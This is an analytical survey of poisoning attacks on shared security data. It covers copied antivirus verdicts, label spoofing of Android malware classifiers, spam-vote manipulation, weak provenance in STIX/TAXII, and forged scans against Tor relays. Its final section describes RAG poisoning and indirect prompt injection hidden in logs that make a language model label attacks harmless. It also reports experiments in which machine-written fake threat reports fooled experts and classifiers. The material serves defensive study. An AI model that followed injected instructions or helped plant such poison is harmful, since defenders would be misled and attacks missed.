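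Even so, the experiment is good evidence that one company's verdict could spread to others without anyone checking the file. Kaspersky knew the files were harmless because it had made them, and it gave them to journalists to test for themselves. ESET also cited an article that seemed to report that at least two products later flagged another trivial program built with the same compiler and settings. If the experiment caused those detections, the companies had copied the verdict and then generalised from it to a program outside the test.

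Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). He said Dr.Web had sent slightly modified clean files to antivirus testing laboratories and told them the files were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at first, and about half of all the products did a week later, although Dr.Web never flagged them itself. This suggests that copying can begin with an ordinary mistake, but the account relies on Sharov's memory of a test from more than three years earlier.

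Antivirus companies had a commercial reason to copy each other's detections. Magazines ranked products by how many files they detected out of hundreds of thousands, too many for the testers to check by hand. Some testers therefore counted a file as malware if several scanners flagged it. A product that correctly passed a harmless file could lose points because its rivals had wrongly flagged it. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement after the experiment, analysts from Kaspersky and ESET agreed that smaller tests with properly checked samples would reduce the pressure to detect files that did not belong in the test.

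### Doctored files and the accusation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious allegation from two anonymous former employees, who said Kaspersky had secretly tricked rivals into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said Eugene Kaspersky, the co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, in part to punish smaller companies he thought were copying his software. By their account, engineers inserted malicious code into common, important programs and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal. A rival that learned to detect the altered version might then flag the original too.

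Kaspersky denied ever running such a campaign. It said it had itself been a victim in November 2012, when someone manipulated it into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. SecurityWeek also reported Kaspersky's account of a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, where antivirus companies exchanged information about the incidents.

Executives at other companies gave Reuters on-the-record accounts that leave little doubt somebody was planting such files. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's antimalware research, recalled that in March 2013 many customers complained that its antivirus program had quarantined printer software. It took him about six hours to work out that someone had added bad code to a legitimate printer file. Microsoft had classified the altered file as malicious, and the original looked too similar to it. His team later found thousands of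 good files altered in this way. AVG's former technology chief, Yuval Ben-Itzhak, said the company received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years. They stopped after it installed special filters and improved its detection engine.

None of these executives identified a culprit, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident. An executive at Avast suspected malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. The case against Kaspersky therefore rests on the two former employees, who declined to describe any specific attack in detail. In the public experiment of 2010, Kaspersky openly added false detections for files it had made itself, which does little to support their claim that it secretly altered other companies' software.

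### Spoofing the labels of harmless apps

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Under Siege*, tested whether an attacker could use altered files to corrupt classifiers trained on VirusTotal labels, a method they call label spoofing. The attacker takes an ordinary Android app and adds one small file that antivirus scanners already recognise as malware. The file is of a type that apps commonly contain, and it goes in a part of the package that the usual malware classifiers do not read. The app works as before because it never runs the added file.

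Scanners flag the app because it now matches one of their signatures, so their verdict is correct in a narrow sense. But a classifier trained on that verdict receives the permissions and program code of a harmless app, labelled "malicious", without the file that caused the match. It therefore learns to classify similar apps as malicious.

The researchers uploaded 160 of these altered apps to VirusTotal. Scanners flagged all of them, with an average of 13 detections out of 62, well above the thresholds of four and five that *MH-1M* and *EMBER2024* use. As a control, the researchers unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 harmless apps without adding anything, and no scanner flagged any of them, so the added file had caused the detections. A rule that counts only unrelated scanners would probably not have stopped the attack, because many companies have their own signatures for the same well-known malware.

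VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at the researchers' request. Lan and colleagues simulated the rest of the attack on their own computers to avoid polluting public data further. They used 20,769 harmless apps from Google Play and 20,329 malware samples from 196 families. They trained classifiers on 80 per cent of the apps and tested them on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits. They changed the labels of some harmless training apps to "malicious" to represent successful spoofing.

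The researchers tested five detectors. Three used a feature set called Drebin, which records an app's permissions, network addresses and calls to Android functions. One of these fed the features to a linear classifier, another to a set of boosted decision trees and the third to a neural network. The other two detectors, MaMaDroid and MalScan, used features that describe how an app's functions call one another, with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The table shows the percentage of harmless apps each detector flagged with its threshold set to catch 95 per cent of malware (90 per cent for MaMaDroid and MalScan).

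| Detector | No poison | 1% of training set | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear classifier | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Drebin, neural network | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| MalScan, random forest | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

A poisoning rate of 1 per cent, or 328 apps, raised false alarms per 10,000 harmless apps from 60 to 70 with boosted trees and from 210 to 280 with the neural network. An operator could instead keep false alarms rare and accept more missed malware. With the false positive rate held at 0.1 per cent, the same 328 apps cut the neural network's detection rate from 55 to 43 per cent. The boosted trees' detection rate fell only from 85 to 84 per cent, less than the variation between runs. Lan and colleagues say that a 1 per cent poisoning rate can put a detector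 out of service, but their figures support this much better for the neural network than for the other detectors.

The attack on a single app was far more efficient. The researchers targeted TikTok by generating slightly different variants of its features and labelling them all "malicious". Five variants made up 0.015 per cent of the training set. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 per cent, four of the five detectors then flagged the unmodified TikTok app in every run, and the neural network flagged it in eight runs out of ten. None had flagged it before the poisoning. The detectors' accuracy on malware hardly changed, so an operator who checked only overall performance would have seen nothing wrong.

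A stricter threshold protected some detectors. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the linear classifier never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 variants, and the boosted trees needed 500 to flag it in every run. The two random forests still flagged it in 80 to 90 per cent of runs with only five variants. The stricter threshold also reduced the share of malware the linear classifier caught, from about 92 per cent to 57 per cent.

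The researchers tested one target and created the variants as lists of features. A real attacker would have to build working apps that produce those features and get each one into the training set. Lan and colleagues describe how an attacker could add function calls that never run, which seems practical, but they did not carry out the whole attack.

They tested a defence that looks for suspicious labels. It compares each training sample with the most similar ones and removes it if most of them have a different label. This can catch an isolated error, but the TikTok variants resembled one another and all had the same false label, so the defence tended to keep them. With 100 variants and the looser threshold, the attack still succeeded in at least 90 per cent of runs on every detector. At the strict threshold, the defence reduced the attack's success in some cases, but it also weakened detection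 considerably. The MaMaDroid detector's detection rate on unpoisoned data fell from 59 to 35 per cent when the defence compared each sample with three others, and to 12 per cent when it used eleven.

Random labelling errors are much easier to tolerate. When its developers flipped 20 per cent of the training labels at random, *CITADEL* (2025), an Android malware detector designed to adapt as malware changes, still scored above 88 per cent on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. This result is reassuring about honest mistakes by scanners, but not about a few false labels aimed at one app.

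Altering an app invalidates its developer's digital signature, so Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies keep a list of legitimate signatures and exempt the original apps from detection. This would suit TikTok, but a small developer is less likely to be on the list and has less influence over a company that blocks its app by mistake. Someone training a classifier could also check which part of an app caused the detections, and leave the app out of the training data if the classifier's input doesn't include that part.

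### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

One incident is often cited as an example of poisoning through VirusTotal. MITRE ATLAS (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attributes the account to McAfee's threat researchers. They noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time. They contained matching text strings, their code was 74 to 98 per cent alike, and they all had the same compilation time. McAfee concluded that someone had used an automatic code-rewriting tool to turn one original into many variants.

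Some of the variants could not run. According to one passage in the catalogue, they "would not always be executable"; according to another, most would not be. Several antivirus companies still classified them as the same ransomware. A variant that cannot run cannot lock anyone's files, so its label is false in the sense that matters to a user. The label was correct for any variant that did run, so the batch probably mixed falsely labelled samples with working ransomware.

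Those observations show that someone could upload a large number of broken files and get antivirus companies to add them to a known malware family. The catalogue also states that the samples poisoned the data used by machine learning models. It names no model and reports no change in any error rate, so that claim is best read as an inference. A classifier trained on hundreds of near-copies could well rely on accidental details of the original file, but its developers could also remove the duplicates before training.

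The motive is equally uncertain. MITRE lists the actor as "Unknown" and gives no references for the case. The uploader might have wanted to corrupt a classifier, waste analysts' time, or see whether scanners would recognise rewritten code. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the same description and credits McAfee, so it is not independent confirmation.

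### Votes on Gmail

Email users can supply labels more directly. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen described how Gmail, in its early years, used clicks on its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. Gmail combined the clicks with its own classifications to calculate each sender's reputation, and immediately marked mail from senders with a very low reputation as spam. The clicks also supplied training data for new filtering rules.

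Spammers try to exploit these buttons. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He did not say how many votes they involved or whether any extra spam reached users, so his account shows that a very large service was attacked but not that the attacks worked.

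Bursztein recommended three general precautions to anyone who runs a filter. The operator should limit how much any one user or small group can contribute to the training data, for instance by giving less weight to each further report from the same user. Before launching a new classifier, the operator should run it beside the old one on the same traffic and look for unexpected changes. The operator should also require the new classifier to pass a test on a carefully chosen set of known attacks and normal messages. Bursztein did not say which of these precautions had stopped the attempts on Gmail.

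Votes can also make a filter block good items. Bursztein described this as a separate form of attack, in which people report content to hurt a competitor or take revenge. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. That campaign targeted a ranking, not a spam filter, but the same method could easily be used against a filter. Bursztein's main advice was never to let user feedback trigger a penalty directly. The operator should first judge whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence.

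An attacker who wants his own spam marked as good can send it to accounts he controls and click "Not Spam" in each. He has few honest voters to outnumber because, as Taylor and colleagues noted, many users rarely open their spam folder. To get someone else's mail marked as bad, he first needs his accounts to receive it. That is easy with a shop's newsletter, which anyone can join, and much harder with private correspondence.

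A newsletter might have 10,000 readers, of whom 30 click "Report Spam" on a typical issue. If an attacker subscribes with 300 accounts and reports every issue, complaints rise from 30 to 330, or from 0.3 to 3.2 per cent of recipients. A filter that treats a 1 per cent complaint rate as a sign of spam would then block the newsletter, although the attacker controls fewer than 3 per cent of the subscribers. The operator could respond by giving more weight to users whose past reports proved accurate.

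False votes also harm different people depending on whether they block good mail or let spam through. A shop whose newsletter is blocked soon notices that its readers have stopped responding, and it can appeal if the operator offers a way to do so. Spam that gets through reaches thousands of people, who each see a few more unwanted messages and have no reason to suspect false votes. Some of them will click "Report Spam", which gives the operator a chance to correct the filter. Good mail in a spam folder is corrected less often because recipients rarely look there.

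## What STIX and TAXII establish about a report, and what they do not

A company that detects an attack can send its findings straight to other companies' security systems, which can start blocking the attacker within minutes. This requires a common format for describing attacks, such as STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), and a common protocol for exchanging the descriptions, such as TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information). The standards body OASIS (2021) approved version 2.1 of both in June 2021. Both build on specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security.

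Before acting on a report, a recipient needs to know who operates the server that supplied it, who wrote it, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it is true. The standards help a great deal to identify the server but very little to establish whether the report is true.

### What a STIX object records

STIX represents threat information as linked objects, each a short block of structured text. An indicator object contains a pattern to look for, such as traffic from a particular network address. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025), a corrected draft of the standard, requires every indicator to have an identifier, a pattern, a creation time, a modification time and a time from which it is valid.

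Most of the fields that would help a recipient judge an indicator are optional. The creator field identifies the person, organisation or system that produced the indicator, but creators who want to stay anonymous can leave it out. The confidence field records how sure the creator is that the information is correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. Creators choose this number themselves, so a poisoner can enter 100, and one honest company's 70 may mean the same as another's 90.

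The dates also depend on the creator's honesty. OASIS lets creators use whatever creation time they consider most appropriate, so an attacker could backdate a copied indicator to make it look like the original. Expiry dates are optional, and an indicator without one stays valid indefinitely. This is a problem for network addresses, because an attacker may give one up within days and the hosting company may then assign it to an innocent customer.

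If an object contains a mistake, only its creator may revoke it, and the revocation is permanent. But OASIS does not specify what recipients should do with revoked objects. A firewall may keep blocking an address from a revoked object unless its operator has set it to remove revoked entries.

Other organisations can respond to an indicator with a sighting, which records that they have seen what it describes. A sighting can include a count and the underlying data, but it only has to identify the object that someone saw. It is also weak evidence of an attack. If an indicator wrongly lists a web shop's address, every ordinary visit to the shop matches the indicator, and software that reports matches automatically could produce fifty sightings of harmless visits. A count of zero can be more informative, because it means that an organisation did not see the indicator.

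An opinion object records how strongly someone agrees or disagrees with another creator's object. An analyst whose firewall has blocked a harmless service could use one to report the false positive. OASIS leaves sharing communities to decide how to interpret opinions, including ten favourable ones that may all come from one person with ten accounts.

Sharing markings restrict who may see an object, or part of it. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a sender can limit a report to named recipients or let anyone read it. Markings protect victims and investigations, but they can hide a report from the people best able to correct it. The owner of a wrongly listed address, for example, is unlikely to be allowed to read it.

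An expert interviewed for *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) called STIX and TAXII "a little light" on where information comes from and how people assess it. STIX 2.1 has fields for both, but nearly all of them are optional.

### What TAXII controls

A TAXII server holds collections of objects. A client, such as a member company's security software, can request objects from a collection or add its own. All of this traffic uses HTTPS, which encrypts it. By checking the server's certificate, the client can confirm that it has reached the right domain and that nobody is changing the data on the way.

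Under OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), each collection has separate read and write permissions, which can differ from client to client. The suggested login method is a username and password, though communities can use others. OASIS lets each community, vendor or product decide who gets an account and what that account may do. A community could therefore comply with the standard whether it interviews a company's security staff before letting the company submit indicators or accepts anyone with an email address.

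After a submission, the server returns a list of the objects it has added, rejected or not yet processed. "Added" means only that the server has stored the object. The server also records when it added each object, separately from the dates inside the object. A large gap between the date added and those dates could alert a recipient to a backdated indicator, although an honest company may have waited before sharing.

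### Who wrote it, and has anyone changed it?

The table shows how far the standards go towards answering each of the recipient's questions.

| Question | What STIX and TAXII provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the server? | A certificate that the client can check | Whether the operator is careful and honest |
| Who wrote the object? | An optional creator field, and a login for the account that submits it | Whether the named creator really wrote it |
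| Has anyone altered it? | Protection on the way between client and server | Changes on the server or before submission |
| Is it true? | Optional fields for confidence, evidence, sightings and opinions | Whether any of these deserve belief |

The login and the creator field can legitimately name different organisations, because a company that passes on another's object unchanged must keep the original creator's name. However, a TAXII server's listing of a collection gives each object's identifier, version and time of addition, but not the account that submitted it. If a dishonest member submits an indicator in a bank's name, other members see the bank's name and may not be able to tell who sent it. The server's operator could prevent this by comparing the creator field with the submitting account.

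New versions raise the same problem. Under the standard, only an object's creator may issue a new version, but an attacker with write permission could submit a changed object under the old identifier with a later modification time. Unless the server's operator rejects it, recipients who follow the standard will treat it as the current version.

A digital signature would expose both forgeries. The creator would sign the object with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could check who had signed it and whether it had changed since. The common properties of STIX objects do not include a signature. A community could add one through the extension mechanism, or sign the whole file that carries the objects, but its members would have to agree on a method, whose keys to trust, and the exact text to sign. The exact text matters because senders may omit a STIX field that has its default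 value, so two valid copies of the same version can differ, and a signature on one would not match the other.

Signatures would not show whether a report was true, because a company that misread its logs would sign the mistaken indicator along with the correct ones.

### One indicator, from submission to block

Suppose a travel agency's booking server has the address 198.51.100.3. (This address is reserved for documentation, so no real server should have it.) A retailer's monitoring software records attempts from this address to reach the login port on three of the retailer's machines. Somebody else sent them and forged the agency's address as the source.

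At 9:00 the software writes an indicator for the address, with a confidence of 60, and submits it to a sharing hub for shops and hotels. An analyst at the retailer could have checked first whether any of the three connections went beyond the opening message.

The hub's server checks the retailer's login and write permission, then stores the indicator. The hub's staff could have asked for the underlying log or looked up who uses the address. At 9:05 the hub's software adds a category and raises the confidence to 80, because the retailer's earlier reports were reliable. Somebody could have questioned the increase, since a good record is a reason to trust the retailer in general but adds no evidence about this address.

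At 9:10 a hotel chain's software downloads the hub's version. The chain automatically blocks any address with a confidence of at least 75, so its firewall stops accepting bookings from the agency. The chain could have checked its own traffic and seen that its hotels exchange bookings with that address every day. It could also have logged matches for a few hours before blocking them, but a real attacker could have continued during that time.

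After the block, the firewall could still report a sudden rise in rejected traffic from a regular partner. The chain could then warn the hub's other members by submitting an opinion that disagrees with the indicator. If nobody noticed the mistake, an expiry date would limit the damage. But if the chain's firewall also reports every rejected booking as a sighting, the indicator will look better supported the longer the mistake lasts.

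The next day, the retailer finds its error and revokes its indicator, but this does not revoke the hub's version. OASIS requires anyone who republishes an object with changes to give it a new identifier and become its creator, so only the hub can revoke the version the hotel chain downloaded.

### How one report becomes three

Suppose a commercial feed takes the hub's indicator, adds its own risk score and publishes it under the feed's name. The operator of a free blocklist then copies the feed's version and changes the description. A bank that blocks an address only when three sources list it now finds it listed by the hub, the commercial feed and the blocklist. The bank sees three creators and three identifiers, but all the evidence comes from three connection attempts at one retailer.

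If each of them had passed on the indicator unchanged, the identifier and the creator's name would have stayed the same, and the bank's software could have recognised a single object. The small additions that made each feed more useful also removed this sign of a common origin. STIX has a "derived from" relationship for linking a changed object to its original, but OASIS only recommends using it. A company may also prefer not to reveal that its product relies on a competitor's.

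The bank could search for indicators that concern the same address. This is fairly easy because OASIS recommends computing an address object's identifier from the address itself, so different companies normally get the same identifier. A match shows that the reports are about the same address, but not that the companies learned about it independently.

Sightings can multiply in the same way. A company that combines other organisations' sightings is supposed to mark the result as a summary, so that recipients do not mistake it for a new observation. The summary setting is "false" by default, so a company that forgets to change it appears to have seen the attack first-hand.

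### Overlap, delay and accuracy

The bank's rule would work better if independent feeds often listed the same attacks. Measurements suggest they rarely do. *TIBlender* (2026) compares six public feeds with 31 days of indicators that its system collected from social media. The feeds include PhishTank, which lists phishing pages, and a US government catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited. Each feed lacked between 83.0 and 99.6 per cent of the relevant indicators.

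Some of this gap comes from the method. The developers counted only exact matches after standardising the format of web addresses, so two reports of the same campaign did not match if they listed different pages. People also post things on social media that the operators of a curated feed would leave out. An indicator missing from all six feeds could be an early discovery or wrong.

Commercial feeds may overlap just as little. Bouwman and colleagues had full access to the feeds of two leading vendors and found an overlap of only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent in their information on tracked threat actors. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites this result as a sign that paid feeds would add little to the sources it tested. That inference is doubtful, because low overlap could equally mean that each vendor sees many attacks that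 the other misses.

Sources that report the same item often do so at different times. Of the 1,126 items that the social media system had in common with the six feeds, it found about 210 (18.7 per cent) before the feed did. The comparison with the APWG's list showed that phishing blocklists can lag days behind one another, so a defender who waits for a second source to confirm a report may get that confirmation only after the attack has ended.

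These studies measure agreement and timing, not accuracy. To measure accuracy, researchers have to establish independently what each address was doing when the feed listed it. They can find some errors more easily, such as addresses that no network was using at the time, but counting those gives only a minimum error rate. Comparing feeds does not establish accuracy either, because they may have copied the same mistake.

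### Why a second source is hard to find

Suppose a second feed lists 4 per cent of the genuine attackers' addresses on the first feed and none of the first feed's mistakes. A defender who blocks only addresses that appear on both will avoid the mistakes but miss 96 per cent of the genuine attackers. Even with ten independent feeds like this to check against, about two thirds of the genuine addresses would have no second source.

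The absence of a second report is therefore very weak evidence against the first. If the defender thinks an address on the first feed is 90 per cent likely to be malicious, its absence from the second lowers that probability only to 89.6 per cent. This helps a poisoner, because an uncorroborated false report looks like most true ones.

Copying also makes a match less informative. Suppose the second feed's operator copies a fifth of the first feed's entries without checking them, and independently finds 4 per cent of the genuine addresses. The second feed will then contain 20 per cent of the first feed's mistakes and about 23 per cent of its genuine addresses. A match raises the defender's estimate that an address is genuine from 90 per cent to only about 91 per cent. Without the copying, a match would be conclusive in this example, because the second feed would contain none of the mistakes.

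A defender therefore needs to know how each source obtained its information before counting the sources.

### Forged scans against Tor relays

In October 2024, an attacker caused legitimate security systems to report harmless Tor relays. Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing encrypted traffic through relays, which are servers run by volunteers. The attacker sent connection requests to port 22, which administrators use for remote logins, on machines across the internet, forging the relays' addresses as the sender's.

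An ordinary connection begins with an exchange of three messages. If an attacker forges the sender's address, the reply to the first message goes to the owner of that address, so the attacker never sees it and normally cannot complete the exchange. But a monitoring system that counts opening messages will still record the relay whose address was forged as the source of a scan. Some of these systems automatically email a complaint to the company that hosts the relay.

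The complaints began on 20 October, according to the Tor Project's own account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024). The first complaints concerned the directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays. Hosting companies including OVH and Hetzner then received complaints about relays. The Tor Project concluded that the attacker probably wanted to get the addresses onto blocklists.

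Reports from relay operators support the view that the attacker chose these targets. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, Enkidu-6 (2024) described having 11 addresses at Hetzner, three of which ran relays. Only those three drew complaints. The chance that three addresses picked at random from the 11 would be exactly the relays is 1 in 165. Another operator, in *Hetzner abuse complaints on port 22*, reported the same pattern with four relays and other servers.

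This pattern could also have meant that the relay software was making the connections itself. But one operator recorded replies from port 22 on several machines, as would happen if someone else had contacted them using the relay's address. A few such replies could have been innocent, since about ten relays used that port. Stronger evidence came on 7 November, when the Tor Project, with help from the security company GreyNoise and others, traced the forged messages to their source and had it shut down. The project did not publicly identify the attacker, and some operators later reported signs of more forged messages.

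The Tor Project reported that only a few relays went offline temporarily and that users noticed nothing, but some operators were hit harder. One reply to gus (2024), in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, described an operator who had lost ten servers at one hosting company and recovered only two, though that operator thought the company might also have had other reasons. Another operator lost a relay without warning. Hetzner forwarded one complaint based on only nine connection attempts over two days.

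One security company sent many of the complaints. The relay operator Pierre Bourdon, in a message quoted in *Re: A plea to ignore abuse reports* (Corallo, 2024), wrote that the company also looked up the addresses on VirusTotal and said the results showed them as infected. The company may have been using the effects of false reports to confirm new ones, if any of the blocklists that VirusTotal consults had acted on similar complaints. Bourdon's message does not show where the verdicts came from.

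Corallo also said that large hosting companies receive so many worthless automated reports that they cannot investigate them properly. Corallo's solution was to discard all complaints from networks that did not answer requests for more information. This saves time, but a real attack reported by one of those networks would go unnoticed.

Each complaint mislabelled a harmless address, but the complaints came from real organisations, not the attacker. The organisations' logs accurately recorded what had arrived. Verifying the reporters' identities, signing their reports or restricting who could submit them would therefore not have helped. The recipients needed to check whether the logs supported the reporters' conclusions.

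A rule that ignored unfinished connections would have stopped most of these complaints. It would also miss some real scans, because someone scanning from their own address can learn from the first reply whether a port is open and then abandon the connection. A more cautious system could record unfinished connections without blocking an address or sending a complaint on that evidence alone.

### Official sharing in the United States

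Legal concerns also make companies hesitate to share reports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies legal protection when they share threat data with one another or with the federal government. The law expired briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, and in September 2026 Congress extended it only until 11 December (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*).

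Business groups want a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law in the annual defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The Trump administration has also called for a multi-year renewal. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has insisted on adding a provision about speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, Roll Call, 2026).

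On 8 December 2026, House lawmakers introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March and again extend the cyber information-sharing law. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) says the law has lapsed "a handful of times" in two years. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts only two lapses.

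A lapse does not prevent companies from sharing, but industry groups and federal officials have warned that it could make them more reluctant. That reluctance could help a poisoner. If a hub receives 990 honest reports and 10 false ones, 1 per cent of its reports are false. If legal worries halve the number of honest reports and the poisoner still sends 10 false ones, the share rises to about 2 per cent.

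An organisation could exchange reports of attacks on AI systems over TAXII without much difficulty, because the protocol can carry formats other than STIX. STIX itself would need additions. Version 2.1 can describe the network address or file used in an attack, but it has no object type for a chatbot prompt, and its incident object is a placeholder with little more than a name and a description. The organisation could define its own extensions, but other companies' software would have to support them. Otherwise, much of the detail would have to go into the description as ordinary text, which a person or a language model would have to interpret.

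## Invented threat reports and the language models that read them

Much of what defenders learn about new attacks first appears as ordinary prose, in a security company's blog post, a warning on social media or a victim's account on a forum. Defenders collect this material because it often appears before official records do. Shafee and colleagues cite a study that found tweets about security flaws up to 148 days before those flaws appeared in the US national vulnerability database. But anyone can report an invented attack by publishing it somewhere defenders' software collects from, without needing malware or an account with a sharing hub.

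### From a blog post to a stored fact

Suppose a blog post describes how a group called Grey Heron used a program called PaperKite to steal records from a hospital, and gives the network address of the server that controlled the program. Software can find the address by matching patterns, because network addresses have a fixed format. This does not work for names, so a model called a named entity recogniser labels "Grey Heron" as a threat actor and "PaperKite" as malware. A second model predicts how the two are related, in this case that the actor uses the malware.

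The system stores the result in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. An analyst can then ask which groups attack hospitals, and other software can use the graph to write alerts.

None of these steps establishes whether the theft happened. The recogniser only finds the names in a sentence, which it can do just as well when the sentence is false.

### How retrieval selects what a model reads

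Many systems also let analysts ask a language model questions. Because the model's training data is out of date, the system first searches a collection of reports and adds the best matches to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

In the usual version, software cuts each report into chunks and converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way and calculates the cosine of the angle between the question's vector and each chunk's. A value near 1 means the two texts are similar in meaning. Kabra and colleagues compared three designs. One places the eight most similar chunks, each of 600 words, in front of the prompt. Another starts from matching entities in a knowledge graph and follows their links to the passages that mention them.

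Similarity measures what a text is about, so a false passage that repeats the words of a question can outrank a true one that answers it indirectly. The attacker needs to fill only a few of the eight places. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with as few as five planted documents among more than 10,000. *DenialRAG* (2026) uses a single document that mentions the correct answer and explicitly denies it. How well this works varies with the model and the defence.

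The attacker usually has to predict the question, which is fairly easy in security because analysts ask about a new domain or group by name. Predicting it may not even be necessary, since *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) presents poisoned rules that rank highly for every type of question its operators ask.

Real systems process documents before indexing them. *Confundo* (2026) reports that existing attacks work only when a document does not trigger this processing, for instance because it is short, so high success rates in the laboratory may overstate the danger. But *Confundo* also develops poison that survives this step, which means ordinary processing is not a dependable defence.

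### Training, retrieval and hidden instructions

If a model is trained on a false report, deleting the report afterwards does not undo its effect on the model. The operator has to retrain the model without the report.

A false report that a model retrieves can mislead it without any retraining. The text enters the model's input only when somebody asks a matching question, and the effect ends when the operator deletes the document, although any rule that an analyst based on it may remain. *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework* (2025) tested this on a system that analyses attacks on internet-connected devices. The researchers changed individual words in the system's stored attack descriptions, and ChatGPT-5 Thinking then gave consistently worse analyses and advice.

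A report can also carry instructions to the model that reads it. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) calls this indirect prompt injection when the instructions come from an outside source, such as an email or web page, rather than the user's prompt. The attacker in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) has no login and sends traffic to a company's public servers, which log its text. A language model later reads the logs. If it follows instructions in them, it may label an attack harmless or leave it out of a summary, which can delay the response even if the model can't run commands.

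Defenders need different checks for false claims and for instructions inserted into reports. Verifying a report's claims would expose an invented break-in but could miss an instruction in an otherwise accurate report. A filter that removes instructions would still let through a plainly worded false claim.

### Fake reports written by GPT-2

Fake threat reports became easy to write several years before today's chatbots. For *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues further trained a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. The training took 23 hours. Given the first sentence of a genuine text, the model wrote a continuation. In one example, it continued a true statement about APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, by placing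 the group in Moscow.

Ten security professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, then judged 56 texts each. Half were genuine and half were fake, and nobody saw both a genuine text and the fake made from it. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes as true, or 79 per cent, compared with 206 of the 280 genuine texts, or 74 per cent. Overall, 47.5 per cent of their judgements were correct, slightly fewer than guessing would produce. (One sentence in the paper puts the accuracy at 36.8 per cent, but the paper's own table supports the higher figure.)

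The participants called about three quarters of all the texts true and could not tell the real ones from the fakes. However, the researchers had forbidden them to use search engines, and a quick search would have exposed the mistake about APT41. The experiment is therefore good evidence that readers cannot recognise a fake by its style, but weaker evidence that a fake would get past an analyst's normal checks. The fakes that participants did catch contained more language errors, which current models seldom make.

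Ranade and colleagues also fed an existing extraction pipeline a fake report about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers compromised a network-monitoring company's software. The knowledge graph already contained some of the attackers' techniques, taken from genuine reports. The pipeline added two more from the fake, "clicks an icon" and "connect the service page". A query for campaigns that involved clicking an icon then returned SolarWinds. A query for the techniques used in the SolarWinds hack returned four answers, two of which came from the fake.

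The researchers describe this as poisoning training data, but their demonstration changed stored facts and did not retrain any model. It shows that a pipeline can turn an invented sentence into a database entry, but one example is not enough to estimate how often that happens. The researchers also suggested that an attacker could insert chosen network addresses to make a defender treat them as harmless, but left this for later work.

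### Fakes that pass the first filter

Shafee and colleagues followed fake text much further, through a pipeline that they assembled from earlier published designs. It has five stages:

1. Software collects text from social media, blogs and other public sources.
2. Models analyse it, starting with a classifier that decides whether each text concerns security.
3. Accepted texts appear on a dashboard, where analysts confirm or reject them.
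4. The system scores each confirmed threat for severity and urgency.
5. Organisations act on the results, and the confirmed texts help to retrain the classifier.

The main dataset contained 31,281 tweets from 2016 to 2018, of which 11,074 concerned security. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o rewrite the security tweets so that they still looked like security tweets but were about something else. One example announces a software upgrade, with a reference number that looks like the identifier of a known flaw and a "performance rating" where a real warning would give a severity score. The researchers repeated the test with 2,000 passages from AnnoCTR, a collection of 400 threat reports.

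The table shows the percentage of fakes that each classifier accepted as security-related. The first column of figures covers the initial fakes, and the others cover those produced after the researchers refined their instructions to ChatGPT.

| Classifier | Tweets, initial | Tweets, refined | Report passages | Longer passages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 87 | 97 | 97 | 96 |
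| ChatGPT-4o | 51 | 75 | 81 | 76 |
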